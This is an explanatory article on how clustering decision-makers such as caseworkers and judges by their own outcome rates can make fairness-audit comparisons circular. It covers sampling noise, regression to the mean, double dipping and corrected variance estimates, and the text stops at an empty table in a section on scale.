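# Clustering decision-makers by their outcome rates in fairness audits: when the result is circular and how to avoid it

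## What does an audit that clusters decision-makers compare?

A fairness audit of decision-makers checks statistically whether the people, offices or systems that decide many similar cases decide them alike. Suppose an auditor calculates how often each caseworker at a benefits office approved applications last year, calls the half with the lower approval rates "strict" and the other half "lenient", and reports that strict caseworkers approve applications less often than lenient ones. This would be true whatever the caseworkers had done, unless they had all approved exactly the same share. Yet most readers will conclude that the office employs two sorts of caseworker and that an applicant's chances depend on which sort handles the case.

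*Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (Auerbach and Sobel, 2026) describes two kinds of standard for judging decision-makers, gold and community. Under a gold standard, everyone decides the same model cases and the auditor scores the answers. Under a community standard, the auditor compares each decision-maker with peers, using the real cases each one handled. The community standard is easier to apply and more common, but it misses discrimination that all the decision-makers practice in the same way. Clustering uses a community standard, because it classes decision-makers as strict by comparing them with their colleagues.

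The audit usually compares outcome rates. An outcome rate is the share of a decision-maker's cases that end a particular way, such as approval or release. An auditor may also compute a group gap, the difference in one decision-maker's outcome rate between two demographic groups. For example, a caseworker who approves 27 of 50 men and 23 of 50 women has a group gap of 8 percentage points.

Figures like these are imprecise for any single person. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, an audit by a data centre at Syracuse University, left out every judge who had sentenced fewer than 50 defendants at a courthouse, and 50 is still a small number for estimating a rate. Pooling gives a more precise estimate, since thirty caseworkers with 100 cases each supply 3,000 cases, enough to estimate their joint approval rate to within a percentage point or two.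 But the auditor needs some basis for pooling, and often has no obvious category to use, such as branch, seniority or training. The auditor then forms groups from the decisions themselves. Such a group is a cluster, whether an algorithm forms it or the auditor cuts the list in half.

The simplest method splits the decision-makers at the median outcome rate. Another common choice is quintiles, five equal groups from lowest to highest. K-means starts from a chosen number of provisional centres, assigns each decision-maker to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until no decision-maker changes cluster. When the only input is one outcome rate, k-means also just cuts a ranked list and differs only in how it chooses the cut points.

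The example throughout is an office with 60 decision-makers, each with 100 comparable cases, where half of all cases end in approval. In version A, every decision-maker has a true rate of 50%, meaning the approval rate they would show over unlimited comparable cases. Their observed rates still differ because each is based on only 100 cases. This difference between observed and true rate is sampling noise, and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. About 44 of the 60 will approve between 45 and 55 cases, and three or four will approve 40 or fewer or 60 or more. In version B, the true rates also vary, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and sampling noise adds to that variation. Gaps between groups are noisier than overall rates. If half of each decision-maker's cases come from men and half from women, the noise in the gap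 between the two approval rates has a standard deviation of 10 points.

A median cut divides either office into a strict half and a lenient half. In version A the labels describe nothing but luck.

### Three claims, and what is circular in each

A comparison is circular when the rule that formed the groups produces all or part of the result. Whether an audit is circular depends on what the auditor claims from the comparison.

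The sorting-rate claim is that the clusters differ on the rate used to form them. This claim is fully circular, because the sorting rule fixes the direction of the difference in advance. In version A, the rule also creates a gap of about eight points. A significance test does not solve the problem. In *Post-clustering difference testing*, Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022) drew 200 values from a single bell curve, used a standard algorithm to split them into two clusters, and applied a t-test, the textbook test for a difference between two averages. Over 2,000 repetitions, the test kept finding a separation where there was none. The p-values were too small because a t-test assumes that the groups were fixed before anyone saw the data.

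The harm from this circularity depends on how much the decision-makers really differ. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated ordinary 90% confidence intervals for the difference between two estimated clusters. The intervals contained the true value only 37% of the time when the data had no real differences, 86% of the time with a medium signal, and 91% with a strong one. So in an office whose caseworkers formed two widely separated groups, the circular comparison would give nearly the right answer. But the comparison would look much the same to an auditor in an office whose caseworkers did not really differ.

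The second-measure claim is that the clusters differ on something else taken from the same decisions, for instance that strict caseworkers have larger group gaps between men and women. Nothing guarantees this result, so calling it circular requires an argument. It is circular if the luck that put a caseworker in the strict cluster also shifted the audited measure, the quantity on which the auditor compares the clusters. This is easy to see when the audited measure is the approval rate for women. Those approvals count toward the overall approval rate, so a run of weak applications from women lowers both rates. The connection is harder to see for the group gap, and there may be none.

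The new-cases claim is that decision-makers labeled "strict" will continue to be stricter than the others. Most readers take the label this way, because "strict" describes a disposition rather than a record of past decisions. The claim is not circular, since later decisions could refute it. But the evidence offered for it is often circular, because the auditor cites the same decisions used to form the clusters instead of held-out cases, which were not used in the clustering.

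Even a difference that reappears on other cases may have little to do with the decision-maker. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, trained prediction models on the past custody rulings of individual French appeal judges and compared them with a general model trained on the pooled rulings of many judges. The best single-judge models reached an F1 score, a common measure of predictive accuracy, of about 93%, against about 83% for the general model. Zambrano reads this as evidence that judges have stable personal patterns, which may well be right. But the judges sat in different courts and heard cases from different families, so a model trained on one judge's rulings can also learn patterns specific to that judge's cases.

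### Why random assignment matters

A decision-maker's caseload mix is the kinds of cases and people they receive. If an office sends its incomplete applications to its most experienced caseworkers, they will approve less often than their colleagues even when everyone applies the rules identically. When the office assigns cases at random, no decision-maker gets systematically harder ones. The remaining differences in mix are due to chance and shrink as the number of cases grows.

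TRAC relied on this principle when it compared 873 federal judges, who had sentenced 301,326 defendants between 2016 and 2020, only with other judges at the same courthouse, where cases are supposed to be assigned at random. In half of the courthouses, the judges with the highest and lowest median prison sentences were at least 16 months apart. TRAC cautioned that a difference between judges is not necessarily an unwarranted disparity, and that assignment is not always random, for instance where semi-retired judges take specialised work. The gap between the highest and lowest judge also tends to widen with the number of judges, even if they all have the same sentencing tendencies, because the two extremes are picked after seeing the results.

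*Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study by Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, compared asylum grant rates among 23 US immigration judges in Los Angeles who had each heard at least 50 cases from Chinese applicants. The rates ranged from 9% to 81%. Sampling noise cannot explain this 72-point range. With 50 cases per judge, the standard deviation from sampling noise is at most about 7 points, so the rates of 23 judges with the same underlying grant rate would span roughly 30 points.

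Auerbach and Sobel object on other grounds. Some judges may be more likely to get certain kinds of case, such as those involving minors, and two judges who served in different years could not have been assigned the same case. Many applicants learn who their judge is before they decide whether to ask for asylum, so the judge's reputation can shape the caseload. In Auerbach and Sobel's own data, which cover later years, different judges held the first and last hearings in 28.7% of cases, so it also matters which judge the outcome is attributed to.

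To correct for this, they used only applications filed before anyone knew who the judge would be, and compared each assigned judge with another who was due in court on the same date. They found limited disparity in cases filed between 2007 and 2014. This suggests that the extremes highlighted in the earlier study were a poor guide to the typical judge. It does not exactly overturn the earlier finding, because it covers different years and averages over judges.

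They add that two judges who each grant half of their cases may agree on every case or on none. An outcome rate measures how often a judge grants cases, not which ones, so a cluster of judges with similar rates can include people who would decide every case differently.

Auditors should test whether cases are assigned to judges at random. *How Eviction Court Governs* (2026), a study of Philadelphia's eviction court, does this with a balance check, which tests whether different judges in the same courtroom and period have similar cases, as they should under random assignment. When cases were grouped by courtroom and month, they differed between judges (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻³⁰). Only the narrowest grouping, by courtroom, day and legal representation, came close to passing, but it covered less than a third of the cases and typically had three cases per group. The study therefore does not treat the assignment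 of judges as random.

Even perfectly random assignment of cases would not resolve the original worry. In version A, every decision-maker has comparable cases, and the strict and lenient halves still appear. Random assignment rules out caseload as a systematic cause of the difference between clusters, but it doesn't remove sampling noise or prevent an auditor from sorting decision-makers by that noise.

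### From Secrist's firms to "double dipping"

The error dates back to at least 1933, when Horace Secrist, an economist and statistician at Northwestern University, published *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business*, based on a long study of department stores and many other trades. Secrist ranked firms by a measure such as profit in the first year of the data, divided them into groups, and tracked each group's average over time. The averages of the best and worst groups moved towards the middle, and Secrist thought competition was the cause.

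The statistician Harold Hotelling reviewed the book that December. *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?* (Friedman, 1992) quotes his argument that the lines would have spread apart if Secrist had grouped the firms by their values in the last year. Hotelling called the convergence a "statistical fallacy, resulting from the method of grouping." A firm at the top in a given year is usually there partly through good luck that does not extend to earlier or later years.

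Secrist protested, and Hotelling (1934) replied with a theorem. It applies when firms are grouped finely by their first-year values, the spread among firms is the same in both years, and the relation between the years is linear. If the correlation between firms' values in the two years is r, the variance among the group averages in the second year is r² times what it was in the first. When r is 0.8, that variance falls to 64% of its first-year value and the distances between group averages fall to 80%, while the individual firms remain as spread out as before. Hotelling argued that this result is mathematical, so there was no need to demonstrate it from masses of business data.

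The auditor who sorted caseworkers into strict and lenient groups makes a version of Secrist's mistake. Secrist saw his groups converge in later years and concluded that the firms had changed. The auditor looks only at the year used for sorting, when the gap between the groups is largest, and treats the whole gap as a lasting difference.

Hotelling also proposed a sounder test of convergence, checking whether the variance among individual firms, not group averages, was falling. Friedman cites the economist Moses Abramovitz's caveat that this test assumes measurement error is equally large in the years compared. Caseworkers' observed rates would likewise move closer together if each handled more cases, even if no one's habits changed.

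Friedman wanted to show that distinguished economists still committed the fallacy. A book on productivity and an admiring review of it had both supported the idea that rich countries were converging with a chart in which countries that were further behind in 1950 grew faster up to 1979. Friedman redrew the chart using productivity in 1979 instead of 1950. Japan and the United States still fitted the pattern, but it nearly disappeared among the other 14 countries. A conclusion can be true even when a circular comparison adds no support for it, and Friedman still thought the convergence was real because better evidence in the same book supported it.

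The error is now called "double dipping", a term from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, defined it as using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it, when the result is not independent of the selection. The problem arises easily in brain imaging because a scan yields on the order of 100,000 small volumes of tissue, and researchers must choose which to examine. The paper also gives an example from behavioural research, in which subjects are divided into subgroups by how well they performed a task. An audit that groups caseworkers by their approval rates makes the same kind of selection. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues examined 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one double-dipping analysis in 57 of them. They did not conclude that the main claims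 of those 57 papers were wrong, because some of the distortions might be small or irrelevant to those claims.

They also showed how large the distortion can get. In one demonstration, they used all of their data to select responsive brain volumes, then used the activity there to predict what kind of object a person was viewing and which of two tasks the person was doing. Accuracy exceeded 90% for both, where guessing would give 50%. The same procedure was equally accurate on random numbers. When they selected the volumes with separate data, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the kind of object, which was still significant. The original analysis gave no way to tell that the task result was an artefact and the object result was real but exaggerated.

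A second demonstration is closer to the second-measure claim. It simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. Volumes were selected by the difference between A and D, then tested for a difference between A and B, whose true value was zero. A test that should give a false alarm in 5 of 100 runs gave one in 20 of 100. The two comparisons were different, but both included A, so noise that raised the measured response to A helped a volume get selected and then also inflated the measured difference between A and B.

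Kriegeskorte and colleagues consider selection harmless when the result would be statistically independent of the selection criterion if there were no effect. Version A is the caseworker example with no effect, so the auditor has to ask whether the luck that made a caseworker "strict" there would also change the measure being audited.

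## How large a gap appears when all decision-makers are alike?

An auditor can calculate the gap for version A before seeing any cases. The observed rates of the 60 decision-makers closely follow a bell curve centered on 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The upper half of a bell curve averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations above the middle, so the lenient half will approve about 50 + 0.80 × 5 = 54% of applications and the strict half about 46%. The gap of 2 × 0.80 × 5 = 8 points is entirely sampling noise.

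If identical decision-makers approve a share p of their cases and handle n cases each, the built-in gap between the lenient and strict halves is about 1.6 × √(p(1 − p)/n). In an office that approves 10% of applications, with 100 applications per caseworker, the gap is 4.8 points. The lenient half then approves 12.4% and the strict half 7.6%, so an auditor who reports ratios will write that applicants are 1.6 times as likely to succeed with a lenient caseworker. At a 50% approval rate, the gap is larger in points, but the ratio is under 1.2.

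Comparing more extreme groups widens the gap. The top fifth of a bell curve averages 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, so the 12 most lenient and the 12 strictest decision-makers in version A differ by 2 × 1.40 × 5 = 14 points. The single most lenient and the single strictest are typically about 23 points apart. K-means with two clusters splits a bell curve in the middle, which again gives a gap of 8 points. With three clusters, it puts about 27% of the decision-makers in each outer cluster, and the outer clusters differ by about 12 points.

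An ordinary significance test makes the 8-point gap look like solid evidence. Each half has 3,000 cases, so the standard error of the difference between the two approval rates is √(2 × 0.25/3,000), or 1.3 points. The gap therefore has a z-score of about 6, well above the usual significance threshold of 2. Identical decision-makers would produce a gap this large roughly once in a billion audits if the auditor had fixed the halves in advance, but they produce it nearly every time when the auditor sorts them by approval rate.

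Adding more cases per decision-maker does not fix the test, because it shrinks the gap and its standard error by the same factor. The z-score stays at about 0.8 × √J, where J is the number of decision-makers. With ten identical decision-makers, it already exceeds 2 on average, and with 240 it would be about 12.

Treating the decision-maker, not the case, as the unit of analysis makes things worse here, although statisticians often advise it and it works well in most audits. Splitting the decision-makers by their rates leaves the rates in each half tightly bunched, with a standard deviation of only 3 points, so a t-test on the 60 rates gives a t value of about 10.

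### When part of the gap is real

In version B, the true rates and the sampling noise each have a standard deviation of 5 points. Since the two are independent, their variances add to 25 + 25 = 50, so the observed rates have a standard deviation of √50, or 7.1 points. The gap between the halves is then 2 × 0.80 × 7.1 = 11.3 points.

To find out how much of this is real, the auditor needs the reliability of the observed rates, meaning the share of their variance that comes from differences in true rates:

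reliability = true variance / observed variance = 25/50 = 0.5

Reliability also shows how much of a deviation to believe. When true rates and noise both follow bell curves, decision-makers whose observed rate is d points from the average have true rates that are, on average, reliability × d points from it. Version B caseworkers who approved 40 of 100 cases have an average true rate of 45%. In version A, where reliability is zero, it would be 50%. (Moving individual estimates towards the average in this way is shrinkage, which raises questions of its own once an auditor publishes the results.)

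The same rule applies to the clusters. In version B, the strict half has an observed average of 44.4% and a true average of 47.2%, while the lenient half has an observed average of 55.6% and a true average of 52.8%. The true gap is therefore 5.6 points, half the observed gap.

If the office then gave everyone another 100 cases, the same two clusters would differ by only about 5.6 points, although nobody had changed. This is regression to the mean, which also made Secrist's groups of firms converge. The luck behind an extreme result does not carry over to new cases. The correlation r in Hotelling's theorem equals the reliability when true rates stay constant and everyone has the same number of cases in both years.

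The real part of the 11.3-point gap in version B is larger than the 3.3 points left after subtracting the 8-point gap in version A. Noise creates an 8-point gap when it alone determines which half each decision-maker falls into. In version B, true differences also affect the split, and noise contributes only 5.6 points. Subtracting the noise works for variances, but not for gaps or standard deviations.

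Noise also puts some decision-makers in the wrong cluster. If the auditor could sort version B by true rates, the true difference between the halves would be 8 points. Sorting by observed rates puts about a quarter of the 60 on the wrong side of the median, which reduces the true difference to 5.6 points but raises the reported difference to 11.3. If the auditor sorted them again using only another 100 cases each, about 20 of the 60 would change clusters in version B and about 30 in version A.

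### How the gap shrinks with caseload

The table gives the gap between the strict and lenient halves for several caseloads. All figures except reliability are in percentage points.

| Cases per decision-maker | Sampling noise (standard deviation) | Version A: gap, all noise | Version B: reliability | Version B: observed gap | Version B: real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 0.20 | 17.8 | 3.6 |
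| 100 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 0.50 | 11.3 | 5.6 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.96 | 8.1 | 7.8 |

Halving the built-in gap takes four times as many cases per decision-maker. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 6,400 cases each, and few caseworkers or judges will ever decide that many under stable rules.

In version B, the observed gap shrinks as caseloads grow while the real gap widens, so the auditor with the least data reports the largest difference when the real one is smallest. If an auditor compares offices, one with 25 cases per person will appear to have twice the gap of one with 400, even if the true rates vary equally in both.

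A minimum caseload, like the 50 defendants TRAC required, reduces the problem but does not remove it. Identical decision-makers with exactly 50 cases each would show a gap of 11.3 points, as large as the observed gap in version B.

Unequal caseloads distort the result further, because the people with the fewest cases have the noisiest rates and so tend to fall in the extreme groups. Suppose that half of the decision-makers in version A have 25 cases each and the other half have 400. In each of the most lenient and strictest fifths, about 10 of the 12 people will then come from the low-caseload half. If new recruits have the small caseloads, they will appear unusually erratic to the auditor, with some far too strict and others far too generous.

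### Judges compared with chance

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the spread that identical decision-makers would show in published figures. TRAC's *Court-by-Court Disparity in Asylum Decisions* lists the lowest and highest denial rates among the judges of each US immigration court. In New York, 36 judges decided 44,657 cases, and their denial rates ran from 9.5% to 91.6%. Identical judges with equal caseloads would typically have shown a gap of about 6 percentage points, not 82. In Atlanta, four judges decided 1,160 cases, and their rates ran from 79.2% to 82.5%. Four identical judges would typically have shown a gap of nearly 5 points, so the 3.3-point gap is not evidence that these judges differ.

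Ranges like these are a common way to report disparity, but they depend on only two people per court. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also compared the judges most and least likely to grant asylum in each court. A quick check is to drop the highest and lowest judges in a court, as Auerbach and Sobel did for the earlier asylum study by Ramji-Nogales and colleagues. The range fell from 72 percentage points to 50 among the 23 Los Angeles judges, and from 83 to 71 among 23 Miami judges who had each heard at least 50 Colombian applicants. For identical judges with 50 cases each, the trimmed range would be about 21 points at most. Noise therefore does not explain these spreads, though differences in caseload mix still might.

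The formulas assume that every decision-maker has the same number of comparable cases. Real courts have uneven caseloads, and the mix of cases changes from month to month. Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2012), in *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?*, handled this by building the chance benchmark from the court's own records.

The researchers studied felony cases begun between 1995 and 2001 in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. A computer randomly assigned each new case to one of the judges then sitting. After excluding murders, cases in specialised courts and others not assigned this way, the researchers had about 34,000 cases and 70 judges. The judges sent 51% of African American defendants and 38% of white defendants to prison or jail. That 13-point difference could reflect differences in the cases, and the researchers did not try to explain it. They asked whether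 it varied from judge to judge, since random assignment should give every judge the same mix of cases.

The simulation has four steps:

1. Calculate each judge's group gap, here the incarceration rate of African American defendants minus that of white defendants.
2. Replace the outcome of every case with the outcome of a case drawn at random from the same month and with a defendant of the same race, whichever judge decided it.
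3. Recalculate all the judges' gaps from these redrawn outcomes and measure how widely they spread.
4. Repeat 1,000 times, and count how often the simulated spread is at least as wide as the real one.

The redrawn data keep each judge's caseload, racial mix and months of service, but remove any link between the judge and the outcome. The redraw for the overall incarceration rate matched cases only by month.

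Abrams and colleagues preferred the simulation to the standard F-test for differences between judges because the F-test relies on large samples, and each judge hears few cases in any one month. They also ran 1,000 tests on data with no real differences. The F-test produced too many p-values below 0.05, while the simulation's p-values were spread almost evenly, as they should be.

The same procedure can be used as a balance check if a characteristic of the defendants is redrawn instead of the outcome. The racial mix varied between judges about as much as chance would produce (p = .26), and so did the mix of men and women (p = .57). *Judicial Favoritism of Politicians* (2020) later used the method to check case assignment in São Paulo's small claims courts.

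The table sets the real spread between judges against the average simulated one. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the judges.

| Measure | Spread between judges | Observed | Simulated, judges alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall incarceration rate | Interquartile range | 13 points | 3 points |
| Overall incarceration rate | 10th to 90th percentile | 20 points | 5 points |
| Racial gap in incarceration | Interquartile range | 11 points | 7 points |
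| Racial gap in incarceration | 10th to 90th percentile | 18 points | 14 points |
| Racial gap in sentence length | Interquartile range | 2.9 months | 4.9 months |
| Racial gap in sentence length | 10th to 90th percentile | 10.5 months | 9.5 months |

Chance explains very little of the difference between judges in overall incarceration rates (p < .001). If both the noise and the true rates roughly follow bell curves, the reliability is 1 − (3/13)², or about 0.95. An auditor who split these judges into harsh and lenient halves would report a gap only slightly larger than the real one.

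The racial gap in incarceration is much noisier. The interquartile range is wider than chance would produce (p = .01), so the judges probably differ. But the same calculation gives a reliability of only about 0.6 from the interquartile range and 0.4 from the wider range. The gap is noisy mainly because only 14% of the defendants were white. A judge with an average caseload sentenced about 70 white defendants, and an incarceration rate calculated from 70 cases has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

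The paper's main result is that the racial gap widens by 18 points from a judge at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th. Judges who all treated race alike would still show a spread of 14 points. Subtracting variances, the true gaps at those two percentiles are about √(18² − 14²), or 11 points, apart. If an auditor selected judges whose observed gaps were 18 points apart, their true gaps would differ by only about 7 points on average, because the observed gaps are partly due to luck. These figures are rough. The paper illustrates its finding with four imaginary defendants whose chances of incarceration reflect the full 18 points, which overstates how much a change of judge would affect those chances.

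There is no evidence that the racial gap in sentence length varies between judges (p = .98), though a 10-month spread would have looked alarming without the benchmark. There is also no evidence of variation in the incarceration gap between Hispanic and white defendants, where the interquartile range was 6 points and the simulated one 9 (p = .97). Several of the observed spreads are far below the simulated ones, which is a little odd, since real data with no differences should land in the middle as often as anywhere else. If the simulation somewhat overstates the noise, the p-value understates the evidence on incarceration of African American defendants.

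That evidence depends on the type of crime. Race-blind judges might differ in how severely they treat certain crimes, and this alone would make their racial gaps differ if African American and white defendants faced different charges. When Abrams and colleagues adjusted for the category of crime, the interquartile range fell to 9.0 points, compared with a simulated 6.9 (p = .046). They found excess variation in non-drug cases (p = .043) but none in drug cases (p = .87). The method also cannot identify which judges, if any, treat defendants fairly, because a wide gap might mean that a judge is harsh on African American defendants and a narrow one that a judge favours them.

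The paper also reports that harsher judges have wider racial gaps. Across 67 judges, a 10-point higher incarceration rate went with a racial gap about 3 points wider. The coefficient was 0.3 with a standard error of 0.15, so the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to one twice as strong. For sentence length, the coefficient was 0.07 with a standard error of 0.17, which gives no evidence of a relationship. Harshness and the racial gap are both estimated from the same decisions, so shared noise could explain some of the association.

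The paper also reports that the racial gap in sentence length was about 153 days smaller for African American judges than for other judges, with a standard error of 80 days. This finding deserves similar caution because the simulation showed no variation in the gap among judges beyond chance, which leaves little for a judge's race to explain.

With noise on this scale, ranking individual judges by group gap is risky. Goldrosen, Ciocanel and colleagues withdrew their estimates for named federal judges after criticism (*"The most discriminatory federal judges" update*, 2021). Variation across a whole court system is easier to establish than any one judge's place in it. *Racial Disparities in Criminal Sentencing Vary Considerably across Federal Judges* (2023) analyzes 380,000 sentences and reports that white defendants' sentences were on average 13% shorter than Black defendants', after adjusting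 for case characteristics and district. For judges one standard deviation above average in estimated disparity, Black defendants' sentences were 39% longer than white defendants'.

### Correcting a measure of spread

An auditor may prefer a single number for how much decision-makers differ, such as the variance of their rates or the gap between the highest and lowest. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that the usual summaries are too large on average. They were comparing a model's accuracy across demographic groups, but the arithmetic is the same when the groups are the caseloads of 60 decision-makers.

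In a simulation of 5,000 people divided evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, six measures of disparity all overstated the true disparity, and the error grew as the groups became smaller. The measures included the difference between maximum and minimum, the average distance from the mean, and the variance. A model can therefore appear to treat speakers of 40 languages more unequally than people in 15 age bands just because the language groups are smaller.

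For the variance, they derived the size of the error exactly. Each observed rate is a true rate plus independent noise that averages zero, so

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

The observed variance is the true variance plus the sampling variance, which is 0 + 25 in version A and 25 + 25 in version B. To correct for this, the auditor estimates each decision-maker's sampling variance as y(1 − y)/n, where y is the observed rate and n is the number of cases, then subtracts the average from the observed variance. If the result is negative, the auditor reports zero. Lum and colleagues trace this estimator to the statistician William Cochran in 1954.

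The auditor can also use the corrected variance to estimate reliability, and from that the real gap between clusters. In version B, reliability is (50 − 25)/50 = 0.5, so the estimated real gap is half of the observed 11.3 points, or about 5.6 points. But the corrected variance still includes any systematic differences in caseload mix, because the correction removes only noise.

The correction is right on average but can be wrong in any one audit. In version A, where the standard deviation of true rates is zero, the corrected estimate would still be 2.8 points or more in about one audit in 20. So the auditor also needs a measure of uncertainty, and the most popular way of getting one fails here.

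In that method, the bootstrap, the auditor draws new samples, with replacement, from each decision-maker's own cases, recalculates the variance each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as an interval. Resampling wrongly treats each observed rate as the true rate. The observed rates in version A already contain noise with a variance of 25, and resampling adds nearly the same again, so the resampled variances average about 50. Subtracting 25 from each leaves them centred on about 25, although the true variance is zero.

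Lum and colleagues tested this with 5,000 people in 100 groups and a model that was 80% accurate for every group. Over 1,000 runs, the 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, with or without the simple correction. When the groups differed and were of equal size, the uncorrected intervals contained the true variance 15% of the time and the corrected ones 68%. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both the original sampling noise and the noise added by resampling from each resampled variance. The resulting "double-corrected" intervals contained the true variance 95% of the time when the groups differed and more than 99% of the time when they did not.

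They then applied the method to the Adult dataset, 48,842 records from the 1994 US census that researchers often use to test fairness methods. They trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year and compared its true positive rate, the share of actual high earners it identified, across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero, which suggested clear disparities by both race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. Some groups were tiny. The oldest age band made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people, and only some of them were high earners. These data therefore cannot show whether the model works equally well for everyone.

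Other established methods serve a similar purpose. A random-effects model, for instance, estimates the variance of true rates directly and can adjust for case characteristics at the same time. Auerbach and Sobel describe how GAO used such models in a 2016 audit of asylum decisions. The confidence intervals for the variance between judges excluded zero, so GAO's evidence that judges differ did not depend only on the highest and lowest rates. However, Auerbach and Sobel dispute whether the judges had comparable cases.

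### Do current fairness toolkits make the correction?

Fairlearn, a widely used open-source toolkit that began at Microsoft, does not adjust for the extra noise. Its function for the difference between groups still returns the largest group value minus the smallest. When Lum and colleagues reviewed the toolkit in 2022, it gave no measure of uncertainty for this figure. The developers have since added bootstrap intervals, according to the *v0.10.0* release notes, but these are standard intervals without that adjustment.

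If the 60 decision-makers of version A were the groups, the function would return a difference of about 23 points. The bootstrap values would centre on about 33 points, even further from the true value of zero. Fairlearn's user guide, *Confidence Interval Estimation*, warns that small groups are noisy and that more resampling makes an interval more precise but not more accurate. It does not mention that the estimated difference between the highest and lowest groups is too large on average.

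EquiBoots' *Bootstrap Estimate Evaluation* recommends more than 5,000 resamples to test differences between groups, but the number of resamples has no effect on this bias. NHS England's *fairness utils* includes a function for "bias-corrected and accelerated" intervals, which shift the ends of the interval to allow for a lopsided bootstrap distribution. This can help, but both ends still have to come from the resampled values, so the interval can't reach zero if every resample of version A shows a substantial spread.

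The R package *fairmetrics*, by Gao, Smith and colleagues, provides confidence intervals only for attributes with two groups. If the two groups are fixed in advance and the auditor keeps the sign of the difference, the problem largely disappears, because noise is as likely to favour one group as the other. This does not help when measuring a spread across 60 decision-makers.

Researchers have proposed several ways to better account for noise. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) estimates results for small groups with a regression model instead of calculating each group's rate separately, and reports considerably better accuracy. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes frequentist and Bayesian ways to quantify the uncertainty. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for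 Fairness* (2025) uses a significance test instead of a fixed threshold, because a fixed threshold treats a disparity in a group of 10 the same as one in a group of 10,000.

A test of that kind suits groups defined by race, sex or age, but not groups formed from the outcomes. An auditor of the 60 decision-makers should instead test whether their rates vary more than sampling noise would explain. If the auditor compares the variance of the rates with the 25 expected from noise alone and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, the test will detect the real differences in version B about 98% of the time. The auditor can run this test using only the rates and case counts that Fairlearn already reports for each group.

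## Is it still circular to cluster on one rate and compare another?

An auditor who sorts caseworkers by overall approval rate may concede that the sorting creates part of the gap in approval rates between strict and lenient caseworkers. The auditor may still argue that the two sets of caseworkers have different group gaps, and that the sorting cannot have produced this result because it used only the overall rate.

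Clustering on one rate and comparing another sometimes avoids circularity. It fails to do so if the same chance variation affects both rates, if the size of the group gap depends arithmetically on the overall rate, or if differences in caseload mix affect both. Audits that compare how cases turned out, such as reoffending after release, have a further problem because the decision determines whose outcomes can be observed.

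### Shared noise

Suppose a caseworker decides n cases, and a share s of them come from men. The true approval rates are m for men and w for women, and the observed rates are M and W. The overall rate is then sM + (1 − s)W, and the group gap is M − W. The men and the women are different applicants, so the noise in M is independent of the noise in W. The two variances are m(1 − m)/(sn) and w(1 − w)/((1 − s)n). The covariance, which measures how far noise moves the overall rate and the group gap together, is

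s × m(1 − m)/(sn) − (1 − s) × w(1 − w)/((1 − s)n) = [m(1 − m) − w(1 − w)]/n

The shares cancel, so it makes no difference how many of the applicants are men, as long as the numbers are fixed.

A lucky approval always raises the overall rate, but it raises the group gap if the applicant is a man and lowers it if the applicant is a woman. These two effects on the gap offset each other when m(1 − m) equals w(1 − w), meaning that the true rates are either equal, as in version A, or add up to 100%, such as 54% and 46%. The auditor's defence therefore holds in version A. The strict and lenient halves will have the same group gap on average, and a standard test will give about the right number of false alarms.

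Comparing the gap between men's and women's approval rates can still be circular when caseworkers are clustered by their overall approval rate. Suppose an office has 60 identical caseworkers who each see 50 men and 50 women, and who on average approve 50% of the men and 20% of the women. The true gap is 30 percentage points for every caseworker, but the half with the higher overall approval rates will show an average gap of 31.6 points and the other half 28.4. A test that should give a false alarm in 5% of audits will give one in roughly a quarter of them, and in more than three-quarters if there are 240 caseworkers.

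Which half shows the wider gap depends on the office. In an office where 80% of men and 50% of women are approved, the rates for women are noisier, and the strict half shows the wider gap by the same 3.2 points. Noise alone could therefore lead two auditors to publish opposite findings about whether strict or lenient caseworkers treat women worse.

Clustering on one group's rate is much worse. An auditor might sort caseworkers by their approval rate for men, as a baseline that discrimination against women cannot affect. In version A, with 50 men per caseworker, a median split on that rate creates an 11.3-point gap in men's approval rate between the two halves, as it would with any 50 cases per caseworker. Women's approval rate is the same in both halves, so the difference between men's and women's rates also shifts by the full 11.3 points. The lenient half will seem to favour men by 5.6 points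 and the strict half to favour women by as much, with a t value of about 5 for the difference between the halves.

A covariance of zero does not rule out circularity for every second measure. Kriegeskorte and colleagues required the result to be independent of the selection, which is a stronger condition. Some auditors report only the size of the group gap, not its direction. Suppose an office's caseworkers are identical and approve, on average, 10% of men and 10% of women. The signed gap then averages zero in both the lenient and the strict half. But rates near 12% are noisier than rates near 8%, so the size of the gap averages about 5 points in the lenient half and 4 in the strict half.

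### Scale

Now suppose there is no noise and the auditor knows every true rate. The odds of approval are the number of approvals divided by the number of rejections. Logistic regression, the standard tool for analysing yes-or-no decisions, measures differences between groups in the logarithm of the odds. Suppose every caseworker has a log-odds gap of 0.5, so the odds for men are 1.65 times those for women. Caseworkers in one cluster approve about half of their cases, and those in the other approve about 90%.

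| Cluster | Men approved | Women approved | Approval ratio (women/men) | Rejection ratio (women/men) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
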